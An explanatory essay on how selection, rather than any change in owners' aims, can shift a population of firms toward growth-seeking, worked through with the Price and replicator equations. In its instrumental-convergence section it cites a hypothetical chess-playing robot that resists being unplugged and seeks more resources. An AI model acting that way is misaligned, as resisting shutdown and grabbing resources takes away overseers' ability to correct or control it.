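# How a population can drift toward growth-seeking when no member's goals change

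## What does it mean for a population to turn toward growth when no member does?

Growth-seeking firms can come to dominate a population of firms even though no firm ever changes its aims, because they expand faster than the others or outlast them. The reasoning comes from evolutionary biology, where a species can change although each organism keeps its traits for life. It also applies to other collections of agents, where an agent is anything that pursues goals.

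Suppose ten firms in the same trade start with one unit of capital each. Eight belong to owners who keep them small, because a larger firm would need outside investors and these owners want to keep making the decisions themselves. The other two owners expand whenever they can. Over some years, the two expanding firms double their capital while the other eight stay the same size. The growth-seekers' share of the total capital rises from two units out of ten, or 20%, to four out of twelve, or 33%. If they double again while the others stay the same, they will hold eight out of sixteen, or half. Their share grows even though no owner has changed goals and the eight small firms have lost no capital.

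Whether this population has turned toward growth depends on whether one counts every firm equally or weights each by its capital. Two in ten firms sought growth before and two in ten seek it now, but the share weighted by capital has changed a lot. Counting firms equally is the right way to find out what a typical owner is after, while weighting by capital is the right way to find out which aims direct the trade's money. Closures can change both shares at once. If nobody had expanded but two of the small firms had shut, growth-seekers would be two out of eight, or 25%, by either measure.

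### Wanting growth and growing

Growth-seeking is a lasting disposition to enlarge one's holdings, whether capital, staff or market share. It is an aim, so a firm can have it and still fail to grow. An ambitious owner may borrow too much and go bankrupt, while a baker who wants only a quiet living may double her sales because a housing estate is built next door. If "growth-seeker" meant "firm that grew", growth-seekers would gain share by definition and there would be nothing to test. In the ten-firm example, the aim and the result go together by assumption. With real firms, researchers have to measure the aim first and then see what happens to the firm.

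The definition doesn't specify why anyone wants growth. Philosophers distinguish an agent's final goals, which it wants for their own sake, from its instrumental goals, which it wants because they help it achieve something else. One of the two expanding owners may love running a big company, so growth is a final goal for him. The other may want the profits to pay for a hospital, so growth is an instrumental goal for her. Both firms double whatever their owners' reasons, so the 33% figure stays the same.

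### Instrumental convergence and the owner who stays small

The argument that instrumental growth-seeking should turn up almost everywhere began with artificial intelligence. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", including a drive to acquire resources. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a short talk on that paper, gives the example of a robot that cares only about playing chess. Unless its designers took great care, the robot would resist being unplugged, because it couldn't play chess unplugged. It would also try to acquire more space, time, matter and free energy, because having more of these helps with almost any goal.

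Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, and its standard wording. He argues that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that an agent who achieved them would be more likely to reach its final goal, for many different final goals and in many different circumstances. He infers that such values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His candidates are survival, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He credits Omohundro but is wary of the word "drive", because an agent can pursue these values without feeling any urge to. For example, most people file their tax returns to stay out of trouble, which would not usually be described as a drive.

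The owner who keeps her firm small is awkward for this thesis. She fits its assumption that agents reason from ends to means. She wants control as a means, for example to employ her children or to keep making the product the way she thinks it should be made. More capital would presumably help with those ends too, but she turns it down to keep control.

Some real owners are rather like her. Gomez-Mejia, Haynes and colleagues (2007), in *Socioemotional Wealth and Business Risks in Family-controlled Firms*, studied 1,237 family-owned olive oil mills in southern Spain over 54 years. Each family could join a cooperative, which lowered its business risk but meant giving up control of the mill, or stay independent and run a greater risk of poor results or failure. The families' choices supported the hypothesis that they will accept the greater risk to keep control. Gomez-Mejia and colleagues describe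 control as something a family needs for the sake of other things it values, such as its identity, its influence and the continuation of the dynasty. Control is therefore an instrumental goal, and these families risked another supposedly convergent goal, survival, to keep it.

The mill owners gave up security rather than expansion, but startup founders face a choice closer to the one in the ten-firm picture. *The founder's dilemma* (Wasserman, 2008) describes it as a choice between being "rich" and being "king". Founders who give away more equity to attract partners, staff and investors build more valuable companies, but often lose the top job. *The throne vs. the kingdom* (Wasserman, 2016) examined 6,130 American startups and found that companies whose founders still controlled the board or held the chief executive's post were significantly less valuable than those whose founders had given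 up control. Part of this correlation could arise because investors push founders out of the companies that are already doing best. Still, the trade-off looks real enough for some founders to knowingly choose control over a more valuable company.

This is consistent with Bostrom's claim, which is about "many" agents, not all. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, also treats the thesis as a claim about the majority of possible goals. It adds that to show agents will converge on some means, one must show that nothing else would serve them better, not just that the means would help. A traveller could get to San Francisco with a $20,000 plane ticket, but she will buy the $400 one. Similarly, the owner could use outside capital to build a bigger firm, but that would mean giving up control, so staying small may better serve what she wants. Bostrom also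 writes that agents with no easy way to acquire resources may often find the investment not worth making, and that the same may be true of agents competing with others of similar power. Many small firms fit both descriptions.

One could even say that she is following the thesis, since keeping one's final goals intact is on Bostrom's list, and a firm whose owner sells control may soon serve the investors' goals instead of hers. On this view, two convergent means conflict, and she has protected the firm's purposes at the expense of its size. I think the analogy is fair, but if taking the money and refusing it both count as convergence, we can no longer use the thesis to predict which will happen. Her choice illustrates the distinction Thorstad (2026) draws in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* between the claim that something would help with most goals and the claim that most agents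 will pursue it.

The ten firms suggest that convergence can appear in who holds the capital, even when owners' goals don't converge. Eight of the ten owners decline to expand, so "agents seek resources" is mostly false of the owners. Yet after two doublings the growth-seekers hold half the capital, and their share keeps rising as long as the terms stay the same. Someone who looked only at where the capital was might wrongly conclude that owners in general come to want growth.

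### Two ways for an average to move

The visitor mistakes one kind of change for another. The biologists Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, call the two kinds transformational and variational. In transformational change, the whole changes because each member does. In their example, the collection of stars evolves because each star passes through much the same life history, from the main sequence to red giant to white dwarf. Lamarck's theory of evolution was also transformational. It held that giraffes' necks grew longer over time because each giraffe stretched for the treetops. Darwin's theory was variational. Giraffes differ to begin with, some kinds persist while others disappear, and the average neck lengthens even though no giraffe has changed its own.

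Growth-seekers' share of capital can change because the mix of firms changes, because the firms' goals change, or both, and the share alone doesn't show which happened. Suppose none of the ten firms grows, but one of the eight owners without growth ambitions hands over to a daughter who wants to expand. Growth-seekers then hold 30% of the capital, close to the 33% they reached by doubling. The two kinds of change can also work in opposite directions. Suppose the two ambitious firms double as before, and then one of their owners decides that the firm is big enough. The remaining growth-seeker holds two units out of twelve, or 17%, which is less than the 20% at the start, even though only the growth-seeking firms grew. The Price equation, an identity from evolutionary theory, splits any such total change into the part that comes from a changing mix and the part that comes from changing members.

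Levins and Lewontin thought that, as far as anyone knew, only living organisms changed in the variational way, and they classed all theories of human history as transformational. The example of the ten firms shows that an industry can, in principle, change variationally too. But the example is imaginary and gives no evidence about real industries, so their claim is still a fair challenge there.

### Three conditions for a changing mix

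Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles and pointed out that the argument applies to any entities that satisfy them, from molecules to ecosystems. Applied to firms, the principles require that firms differ, that the differences last, and that the differences affect growth or survival.

The first condition is necessary because if all ten owners wanted growth equally, or none did, unequal luck could not change the proportion who wanted it.

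It is harder to say what has to last. Lewontin wrote that fitness must be heritable, where fitness is roughly the factor by which a type multiplies over a period (two for the expanding firms, one for the rest). Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, shows that the trait must be heritable, rather than fitness. Suppose tall parents have more children than short ones, and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller on average even if height makes no difference to how many children *that* generation has. For a firm, the owner must keep her attitude to growth, and whoever takes over from her must share it. If the extra growth later stops, the shift that has already taken place will remain.

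Firms do not have offspring as giraffes do, so one might doubt that a biological recipe covers them. Godfrey-Smith discusses what he calls culling, in which one type dies off faster than another and nobody reproduces. He leans toward saying that this is only part of natural selection, but the proportions still change. Papale (2021), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, goes further and drops reproduction from the conditions. For a minimal kind of natural selection, he requires only differences that bear on fitness and what he calls memory, a correlation between the make-up of the population at one time and its make-up at the next. One of his cases is the quaking aspen, a tree that can send up new trunks from a shared root system and so grow larger instead of multiplying. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the importance of lineage-forming reproduction in evolution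 by natural selection*, reply that reproduction remains important in the full-blown cases, which build up new adaptations. This dispute does not affect the example of the ten firms, because they build no adaptations and only their shares of the capital change.

The last condition can be met without a struggle. Lewontin notes that selection occurs between two strains of bacteria in a flask with more food than either can use, so long as one divides faster. In the same way, the eight small firms lose share without losing a single customer. Whether a difference has this effect depends on the surroundings, though. Lewontin reports test-tube experiments by Spiegelman's group on RNA molecules that an enzyme copies repeatedly. When the mixture contained a chemical that hindered copying, ordinary molecules took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical,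 both doubled every minute, so the mutant's difference had no effect on their proportions. An appetite for expansion could likewise help a firm grow in one market and have no effect, or do harm, in another.

This last condition also separates the effect from luck. "Drift" here means a gradual change in a population average in one direction, whereas biologists use "genetic drift" for the random changes in proportions that happen when some individuals leave more descendants by chance. If lightning burned down two of the eight small firms, the growth-seekers' share would rise, but the next fire could just as easily reverse that. In a population of ten, such accidents can easily outweigh a real tendency. A change counts as drift toward growth-seeking only if it happens because wanting growth tends to make firms grow more or last longer.

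The ten firms meet all three conditions because the example was designed that way. Whether real firms meet them strongly enough for the mix to shift measurably is an open question. If they do, instrumental convergence could still be stated as a claim about what agents with many different final goals will pursue, which is the individual reading that Bostrom's wording suggests. It could instead be restated as a claim about which agents will come to hold most of the resources. The owner who stays small is not a counterexample to this population reading.

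## How does the Price equation separate a changing mix from changing members?

George Price published the equation that bears his name in 1970, hoping for a general theory of selection that would apply beyond biology. Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, works through one of Price's examples. A shopper picks the good apples from a grocer's stock, so the average apple in her basket is better than the average apple in the shop, although no apple has improved. Suppose there are three apples, of quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and she takes only the best. The average rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If she also bruises the apples while choosing, lowering the quality of each by 0.05, her basket averages 0.85. The total rise of 0.35 then consists of a gain of 0.40 from choosing and a loss of 0.05 from bruising.

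The Price equation separates the same two sources of change in any population observed at two dates. For firms, unequal growth and survival correspond to the shopper's choices, and owners changing their minds corresponds to the bruising.

### From an average to the equation

Label each member of the population with a number, i. Four quantities describe it:

- qᵢ is the member's share of the population at the first date. The shares add up to one.
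- zᵢ is the trait of interest. Here it is 1 for a firm that seeks growth and 0 for a steady firm, so the average of z is simply the growth-seekers' share.
- wᵢ is the member's fitness over the period, which is 2 for a firm that doubles its capital and 0 for one that closes.
- Δzᵢ is the change in the member's own trait. It is 1 for a steady firm that turns to growth, −1 for a growth-seeker that settles down, and 0 for a firm that keeps its aim.

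A bar marks an average over the population, so z̄ is the average trait and w̄ is the average fitness. E(…) is also an average, weighted by the starting shares. A prime marks a value at the second date. Members need not count equally. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, points out that one may, for instance, give physically larger individuals larger shares.

Biologists usually compare parents with offspring. A surviving firm is its own "offspring", just as each apple in the basket descends only from itself.

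The derivation, which follows Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, starts from what an average is. At the first date z̄ = Σ qᵢzᵢ, where Σ means "add up over all members", and at the second z̄′ = Σ q′ᵢz′ᵢ. Here q′ᵢ is the share of the later population that comes from member i, whatever aim that member now has. A steady firm that turns ambitious therefore stays in its own row of the accounts. The change in the average is

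Δz̄ = Σ q′ᵢz′ᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ

Now imagine a halfway population, in which every firm has reached its later size but still has its earlier aim. Its average is Σ q′ᵢzᵢ. Adding and subtracting that quantity leaves the total unchanged and sorts it into two parts:

Δz̄ = Σ (q′ᵢ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σ q′ᵢΔzᵢ

On the way to the halfway population only the shares change, and on the way from there to the actual later population only the aims change. That is the whole idea, and the remaining steps rewrite it in terms of fitness. A member's later share is its earlier share multiplied by its fitness relative to the average, so q′ᵢ = qᵢwᵢ/w̄. Substituting this into the part about shares gives

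Σ (q′ᵢ − qᵢ)zᵢ = (E(wz) − w̄z̄)/w̄

The bracket contains the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is the definition of the covariance of w and z. It is positive if members with a high z tend to have a high w, and negative if they tend to have a low one. The same substitution turns the part about aims into E(wΔz)/w̄. The Price equation is the sum:

**Δz̄ = Cov(w,z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄**

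The covariance part is the selection term. The other part is the within-member term, which biologists call the transmission term. If no member's goals change, every Δzᵢ is zero, so the within-member term is zero and selection accounts for the entire change. But a zero within-member term doesn't prove that no member's goals changed, because it is also zero when owners switch in both directions and the switches cancel out.

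Fitness appears in the within-member term because a change in an owner's aim counts in proportion to the firm's later size. If an owner triples her firm and then loses interest in growth, the average moves more than it would if her firm had stayed the same size. A firm that closed has no later aim to record, but its fitness is zero, so it drops out of the term.

In the ten-firm example, both ambitious firms doubled, and then one of their owners gave up on growth. The selection term was +13.3 percentage points and the within-member term was −16.7, for a net fall of 3.3.

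### One hundred firms, counted two ways

A larger example shows how much depends on the choice of shares. Suppose 100 firms start with one unit of capital each. Eighty are steady and 20 seek growth, and no owner changes her aim. Over ten years, 90% of the steady firms survive, all at their original size. Only 70% of the growth-seekers survive, but those that do grow to 2.5 times their original size.

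At the end there are 72 steady firms and 14 growth-seekers, so the share of firms that seek growth has fallen from 20% to 16.3%. The steady firms hold 72 units of capital and the growth-seekers hold 14 × 2.5 = 35, so the growth-seekers' share of capital has risen from 20% to 32.7%.

When we count firms, each survivor has a fitness of 1 and each failure has a fitness of 0. Average fitness is then 0.9 among steady firms, 0.7 among growth-seekers and 0.86 overall. Since z is zero for every steady firm, only growth-seekers contribute to E(wz), which is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Subtracting w̄z̄ = 0.86 × 0.2 = 0.172 gives a covariance of −0.032. Dividing this by the average fitness of 0.86 gives −0.037, which is the fall of 3.7 points.

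When fitness is measured in capital, the growth-seekers' average is 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75, because seven in ten survive and each survivor ends with 2.5 units. The steady firms still average 0.9, and the overall average is 1.07. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.75 − 1.07 × 0.2 = 0.136, and dividing by 1.07 gives a rise of 12.7 percentage points.

| | Counting firms | Weighting by capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average fitness, steady firms | 0.90 | 0.90 |
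| Average fitness, growth-seekers | 0.70 | 1.75 |
| Average fitness, all | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| Cov(w,z) | −0.032 | +0.136 |
| Selection term | −3.7 points | +12.7 points |
| Growth-seekers' final share | 16.3% | 32.7% |

For a trait that is either 0 or 1, the covariance simplifies to z̄(1 − z̄) multiplied by the difference between the two groups' average fitness. The first factor is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in both columns, so the sign depends entirely on the difference in fitness. Counting firms measures only survival, which growth-seeking made less likely. Counting capital also includes the survivors' growth, which more than made up for the failures. Growth-seekers would have gained share of capital as long as their survivors grew by more than about 29%, since 0.7 × 1.29 is roughly 0.9, the average fitness of steady firms.

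A researcher who sent one questionnaire to every surviving firm would therefore report that ambition was declining, while a bank that looked at where its loans had gone would report that it was spreading.

### When some owners change their minds

Now suppose a tenth of the surviving steady capital, 7.2 units out of 72, switches to growth-seeking aims, perhaps because heirs with bigger plans take over. Growth-seekers then hold 42.2 units out of 107, or 39.4%. The selection term is still 12.7 points, and the within-member term is (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1) / 1.07, or 6.7 points. The changing mix accounts for about two-thirds of the total rise of 19.4 points.

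In a count of firms, the two terms can have opposite signs. If seven of the 72 steady firms switch to seeking growth, growth-seekers number 21 out of 86, so their share rises from 20% to 24.4%. Selection lowers the share by 3.7 points, and the switches raise it by 8.1. Someone who saw only the overall rise might wrongly conclude that competition had favoured ambitious firms.

The size of each term depends partly on convention, because the halfway population can also be built by changing the aims first, while every firm still has its original size, and changing the sizes afterwards. A tenth of the original 80% of steady capital then switches, so the within-member term is 8.0 points instead of 6.7, and the selection term falls to 11.4, leaving the total the same. The within-member term is larger in this version because steady firms held a larger share of the capital at the start of the decade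 than at the end. Frank reports that the philosopher Samir Okasha prefers this version because it keeps fitness out of the term that describes members' own changes. Frank thinks each version suits different problems. In this example the choice moves 1.3 points from one term to the other without changing the broad result, but an author who reports such a split should say which version it is.

*Population Thinking and Evolutionary Economic Analysis* (Andersen 2004) applies the Price equation to the study of industries. The trait is productivity, the weights are firms' shares of capital, and fitness is one plus the growth rate. Andersen calls the within-member term the innovation effect and the other term the selection effect. The innovation effect includes everything that changes a firm's own productivity, such as imitation and learning, and it can be negative if firms fail to pass on what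 they know. The name fits changes in aims less well, since an owner who loses interest in expansion isn't innovating in the usual sense, but the arithmetic is the same. Andersen also quotes the economist Stanley Metcalfe's remark that evolutionary economists had been using the Price equation for years "without realising it". Related splits are now common in studies of real industries.

Andersen stresses that the members need not be firms. They could be regional industries, plants or work groups, and what looks like change within a member at one level may be selection at the level below. For example, a company might have two equal divisions, one run by an expansionist and the other by a manager who likes things as they are. If the expansionist's division doubles, the growth-seeking share of the company's capital rises from a half to two-thirds. This counts as within-member change if the members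 are companies, but entirely as selection if they are divisions, because neither manager has changed her mind. One can apply the equation again to the within-member term as long as there are smaller units to examine. The statement that "no member's goals changed" is therefore unclear unless it specifies who the members are.

### New firms and mergers

The derivation assumed that every member of the later population comes from a member of the earlier one, but a newly founded firm has no ancestor. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*, extended the equation to allow any pattern of links between the two populations, including later members with no link to the earlier population. They had processes such as migration in mind, and a start-up enters an industry much as an immigrant enters a population.

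Frank gives a simpler version. Let p be the newcomers' share of the later population and z̄* their average trait. The later average is then a mixture of the newcomers' average and that of the established members, so

Δz̄ = (1 − p) × (selection term + within-member term) + p × (z̄* − z̄)

Suppose that 14 new firms replace the 14 that closed, each with one unit of capital, and that half of them seek growth. No established owner changes her aim. In a count of firms, the newcomers' share p is 0.14. The established firms contribute 0.86 × (−3.7) = −3.2 points and the newcomers 0.14 × (50 − 20) = +4.2 points, so growth-seekers end at 21%. When firms are weighted by capital, the newcomers matter less because they start small. They add 3.5 points and the established firms add 11.2, so growth-seekers end with 34.7% of capital.

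New entrants can therefore also shift a population toward growth-seeking while no member changes its goals, even if growth-seekers don't outgrow or outlast anyone. If business schools made ambition fashionable among founders, the average ambition of firms would rise even in a trade where ambition brought no advantage. Anyone who measures the effect of competition has to keep the effect of entry separate.

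Mergers are easier to handle, because Frank's definitions allow a later member to have several ancestors, each credited with a fraction of it. For spin-offs, a researcher must decide whether to treat a firm founded by former employees as a descendant of their old employer or as a newcomer. The equation balances either way, but the choice determines which term includes the event.

### Growth achieved and growth sought

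So far z has stood for an aim. If z is instead fitness itself, the covariance of w with z becomes the covariance of w with w, which is its variance, written Var(w). The Price equation then reads

Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄ + E(wΔw)/w̄

If every member keeps its growth factor from one period to the next, the within-member term is zero and

Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives this result as a version of R. A. Fisher's 1930 fundamental theorem of natural selection. Because a variance is never negative, average fitness can only rise or stay the same. If one measures fitness relative to the average, so that w̄ is 1, average fitness rises by exactly the variance in fitness.

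In the 100-firm example, the two types have growth factors of 0.9 and 1.75. Weighted by capital, the variance in growth factor is 0.16 × 0.85² = 0.116, and dividing by the average growth factor of 1.07 gives 0.108. If each type does as well in the next decade as in the last, the average will rise by that amount, from 1.07 to 1.18. Neither type needs to improve, because the faster-growing type now holds a larger share of the capital.

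The increase is larger, but tells us less, when measured by individual firms' growth records. At the end of the decade, 72 units of capital are in steady firms that stayed the same size, and 35 are in growth-seeking firms that grew 2.5-fold. Weighted by this final capital, the average growth multiple is 1.49. Weighted by starting capital, including that of firms that later failed, it is 1.07. Such a gap appears whenever firms grow at different rates, whatever the reason. Even if coin tosses determined every firm's growth, most of the capital would end up in firms with strong growth records.

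Growth achieved thus drifts upward almost by definition, at least in the backward-looking sense. Growth-seeking need not, because its selection term is the covariance between an aim and a result, which can be positive or negative. In the count of firms it was negative, so evidence that large firms have grown a lot is not evidence that competition favours ambition.

Whether *future* growth also rises depends on whether members keep their growth factors. Harris notes that Fisher's result no longer holds once offspring differ appreciably from their parents, since most mutations lower fitness. A type with very high fitness may even lose out to a less fit type if the slightest change ruins its offspring while the rival's offspring do nearly as well as their parents. Experiments with viruses support this. A firm whose rapid growth depended on one gifted founder would be in a similar position.

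Fisher may never have meant to predict that average fitness rises. Frank (2026) recounts in *Causal attribution by the chain rule* that Fisher insisted in 1941 that he had never written about the evolution of average fitness. His theorem concerned only the part of the change in average fitness that comes from shifting gene frequencies, with the average effect of each gene on fitness held constant.

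### What can an identity show?

The derivation uses only definitions and algebra, so it holds for any two populations, regardless of how firms compete or why owners want what they want. Some critics regard this as a fatal weakness. Frank's 2012 review quotes Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield, who called the equation "the mathematical equivalent of a tautology". It also describes how Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues likened the equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that a team should always score one more goal than its opponent, which is always correct but never helps anyone win.

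Gardner replies that the advice would help a child who had never seen football, because she would learn from it what winning is. In his view the Price equation likewise defines selection, and researchers who lack a common definition can argue for decades without noticing that they agree. His example is the quarrel between biologists who explained altruism by benefits to relatives and those who explained it by benefits to groups. He argues that the Price equation showed these were two ways of dividing the same total. He grants that the equation predicts nothing by itself. Frank points out that he himself called it a mathematical tautology in 1995 and meant no insult. Much of mathematics consists of writing one quantity in two ways, and the new form is valuable for what it makes visible.

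This is a good answer to the charge of triviality. The 100-firm example is trivial in this sense, yet few people would guess from a fall to 16.3% that growth-seekers had gained so much of the capital. But van Veelen has a more serious objection, that people take the terms to mean more than they do. In *The problem with the price equation* (2020), he argues that the terms have a meaningful interpretation only under restrictive assumptions.

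The covariance can also be written as β × Var(z), where β is the slope of the straight line that best fits fitness against the trait. This form can mislead because the slope looks like an estimate of what the trait does to fitness. van Veelen (2024), in *The Generalized Price Equation*, shows that fitting a curve instead of a line can give a different equation, with different coefficients, that is also an identity. All of these equations balance for any data, so balancing cannot show that an equation's coefficients describe how fitness really works. Only statistical comparison of models with data can do that. Gardner's position is that the equation never assumed a straight line, and that the slope multiplied by the variance gives the correct amount of selection however badly the line fits. Both claims are true, because Gardner is describing how far selection moved the average, while van Veelen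 is describing what the trait does to those who have it.

The distinction would matter if one scored growth-seeking from 0 to 10. Suppose moderately ambitious firms did best, while timid and reckless firms did equally badly. The best-fitting straight line could be flat and the selection term zero, even though ambition affected how well firms did. This problem does not arise when the trait is only 0 or 1, as in the 100-firm example, because a straight line passes exactly through the two groups' averages. Van Veelen notes this exception himself.

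His worry about small numbers applies to the example. He describes a population of two parents, one with a gene and two offspring, the other with neither. The slope is 2 and the Price equation balances, but nobody should conclude from two individuals that the gene adds two offspring. In the example, six of the 20 growth-seekers failed, against eight of the 80 steady firms. If ambition didn't affect survival and 14 of the 100 firms were going to fail anyway, six or more of the failures would be growth-seekers about three times in a hundred by chance alone. That is suggestive, though hardly conclusive. The selection term is −3.7 points whether or not ambition affected survival, because it includes luck. Gardner removes chance from the term by defining fitness as an expected value, the average over all the ways that events might have gone. That is the right quantity for deciding whether a population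 is drifting toward growth-seeking or has just had an unusual decade. But a real industry has only one history, so researchers must estimate the expected value with a statistical model, as van Veelen wants.

Even when luck contributes nothing to the selection term, ambition may not have *caused* the faster growth. If growth-seekers happened to cluster in a booming line of business, they would gain share even if their ambition did nothing for them. As a partial remedy, Frank describes estimating the effects of several traits on fitness at once and dividing the selection term among them. But he acknowledges in his 2026 paper that the split is pure description, and acquires a causal meaning only when someone specifies a what-if comparison, such as how the firms would have fared with different aims but the same products and customers. He notes that demographers have long used the same algebra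 to compare death rates. One country may have more deaths per head than another because its people are older or because they are less healthy at each age. The algebra measures both contributions but doesn't explain why the people are less healthy.

According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, Price told the biologist W. D. Hamilton in 1973 that the equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not distinguish selection pressure from the properties of the population. The 100 firms illustrate his complaint. Their covariance, weighted by capital, was 0.16 × 0.85, where 0.85 is the growth-seekers' advantage and 0.16 reflects only how many of them there were at the start. If there had been 50 firms of each kind at the start, with the same advantage, the selection term would have been 16.0 points instead of 12.7. Two industries can therefore have different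 selection terms even when growth-seekers have the same advantage in both.

For the same reason, we can't forecast the next ten years by adding another 12.7 points. The mix will be different by then, and the advantage may be too, so a forecast needs a rule for how each type grows.

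## How fast can the mix shift, and what stops it?

The simplest rule is that each type's capital grows at a constant percentage rate. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, worked out how this kind of growth changes each type's share of a population. They modelled conflicts between animals, assuming that each animal uses one strategy all its life and passes it on to its offspring. Their result, now called the replicator equation, suits firms whose owners never change their aims, because it describes how the shares of fixed types change.

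### From growth rates to shares

Suppose that type i holds a share xᵢ of all capital and that its capital grows at the rate rᵢ. Let r̄ be the average growth rate, weighted by those shares. Then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

where dxᵢ/dt is the speed at which the share changes. A type loses share whenever its capital grows more slowly than average.

With only two types, let x be the growth-seekers' share of capital and s their advantage, meaning their growth rate minus that of the steady firms. The average growth rate then lies below the growth-seekers' own rate by s(1 − x), so the equation becomes

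**dx/dt = s·x(1 − x)**

The advantage s is measured across the whole type, so capital lost when growth-seekers fail reduces it. A recession that lowers every firm's growth by two percentage points leaves s unchanged and has no effect on the mix.

This is the selection term of the Price equation, applied to a very short period. For a trait that is either 0 or 1, that term is the trait's variance, x(1 − x), times the difference in fitness, divided by average fitness. Over a day, every firm's growth factor is close to 1, so dividing by the average makes almost no difference. *The virial theorem and the Price equation* (2023) gives the general continuous-time version, in which growth rates replace growth factors. Page and Nowak connected the two frameworks in 2002, according to a set of notes titled *Unified Theory Of Evolution*.

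Unlike the Price equation, the replicator equation can give a forecast, because it adds an assumption about how fast each type grows. That assumption may be false.

A population can also follow the replicator equation without selection. Taylor and Jonker note that a successful strategy may spread because its users have more offspring or because other individuals switch to it. Suppose no firm grows, but each year a steady owner has a 3% chance of becoming a growth-seeker if everyone around her is one, a 1.5% chance if half are, and so on in proportion. The growth-seekers' share then follows the same curve as it would with a 3-point growth advantage. In the Price equation, the whole change would fall in the within-member term. A researcher has to follow individual firms to tell the two cases apart.

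### How long does a takeover take?

The equation is easiest to solve in terms of odds, the ratio of growth-seeking capital to steady capital. Both amounts grow exponentially, so their ratio does too, at the rate s:

x/(1 − x) = [x₀/(1 − x₀)] × eˢᵗ

Here x₀ is the starting share and t is the time. If growth-seekers start with 5% of the capital, the odds are 1 to 19. With a 3-point yearly advantage, the odds double about every 23 years. They reach 1 to 1, or half the capital, after ln(19)/0.03 ≈ 98 years, and 19 to 1, or 95%, after 196 years.

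The growth-seekers' share rises slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. It rises by about 0.14 percentage points a year when they hold 5% of the capital, 0.75 points when they hold half, and 0.14 points when they hold 95%. A researcher who studied only the first twenty years would see a rise from 5% to just under 9% and could easily put it down to chance. The rate changes because it is proportional to x(1 − x), which is small when nearly all the capital is of one type. *The reason why profitable firms do not necessarily grow* (Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe, 2014) describes a general version of this relationship for economics, which Metcalfe named the Fisher Principle and under which the average behaviour in a population changes at a rate that depends on how much variety there is.

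The time to reach half the capital depends on the starting share and on the advantage:

| Starting share | 1-point advantage | 3-point advantage | 10-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 294 years | 98 years | 29 years |
| 1% | 460 years | 153 years | 46 years |
| 0.1% | 691 years | 230 years | 69 years |

With a 3-point advantage, a type that starts ten times rarer takes about 77 years longer. Lo and Zhao (2026) prove a similar result in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* for a population whose conditions vary at random from one generation to the next. When the better-adapted type starts at a very small share x₀, the expected delay grows in proportion to the logarithm of 1/x₀, divided by that type's growth advantage. They call this delay the "seed penalty", and it has no upper limit unless members can learn.

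In the 100-firm example, growth-seekers' capital grew by a factor of 1.75 in a decade, while steady firms' capital fell by 10%. The ratio of growth-seekers' capital to steady firms' capital therefore rose by a factor of 1.94, a yearly growth advantage of about 6.6 points. If that advantage lasts for four decades, growth-seekers' share of capital will rise from 20% to 32.7%, then 48.6%, 64.8% and 78.1%. The gains are 12.7, 15.9, 16.2 and 13.4 points, although the advantage is the same in every decade.

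*Cancer Evolution*, a review of mathematical models of tumours, reports that when each type's fitness is constant, the fittest type eventually takes over and all the others go extinct. Among firms, a type can go extinct in this sense, with its share of capital falling toward zero, while the amount of capital it holds still grows. Suppose that steady capital grows by 1% a year and growth-seeking capital by 4%. The steady firms' share takes 196 years to fall from 95% to 5%, and their capital grows sevenfold in that time.

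The assumption of a constant advantage is much harder to accept. Metcalfe's principle applies to selection "in a constant environment", and Holm and colleagues say its conditions seldom hold in economic life. Few trades keep the same technology, taxes and sources of finance for 98 years. The table is therefore best read as a guide to how large an advantage would have to be, and how long it would have to last, to transform an industry. A ten-point advantage could do so within a human lifetime, but a one-point advantage hardly could.

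### New firms can hold the mix in place

The replicator equation has no place for firms founded along the way. Suppose that each year new firms supply a fraction e of all capital, and that growth-seekers own a share xₑ of this new capital. Entry pulls the mix toward xₑ, and pulls harder the further away the mix is:

dx/dt = s·x(1 − x) − e(x − xₑ)

The added term is the continuous-time version of the Price equation's correction for newcomers. The share stops changing when the two terms are equal.

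Suppose again that growth-seekers have a 3-point advantage and own 5% of new capital. If entrants supply 2% of capital a year, growth-seekers' share settles near 41%. If entrants supply 4%, it settles near 14%, even though growth-seekers still outgrow steady firms by 3 points. Entry also slows the rise in their share. With 2% entry, it takes about 150 years to go from 5% to 30%, compared with 70 years without entry.

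At the 41% balance, selection adds 0.73 points a year to the share and new firms take away the same amount, so a steady share is poor evidence that selection is absent.

If every new firm is steady (xₑ = 0), the growth-seekers' share settles at 1 − e/s when e is less than s. With 2% entry and a 3-point advantage, that is 33%. When e is greater than s, their share falls toward zero, even though they still outgrow every steady firm. *Cancer Evolution* describes a related threshold in models where cells mutate, a critical mutation rate above which selection can no longer maintain a population's genetic information. When xₑ is greater than x, entry speeds up the shift instead of slowing it.

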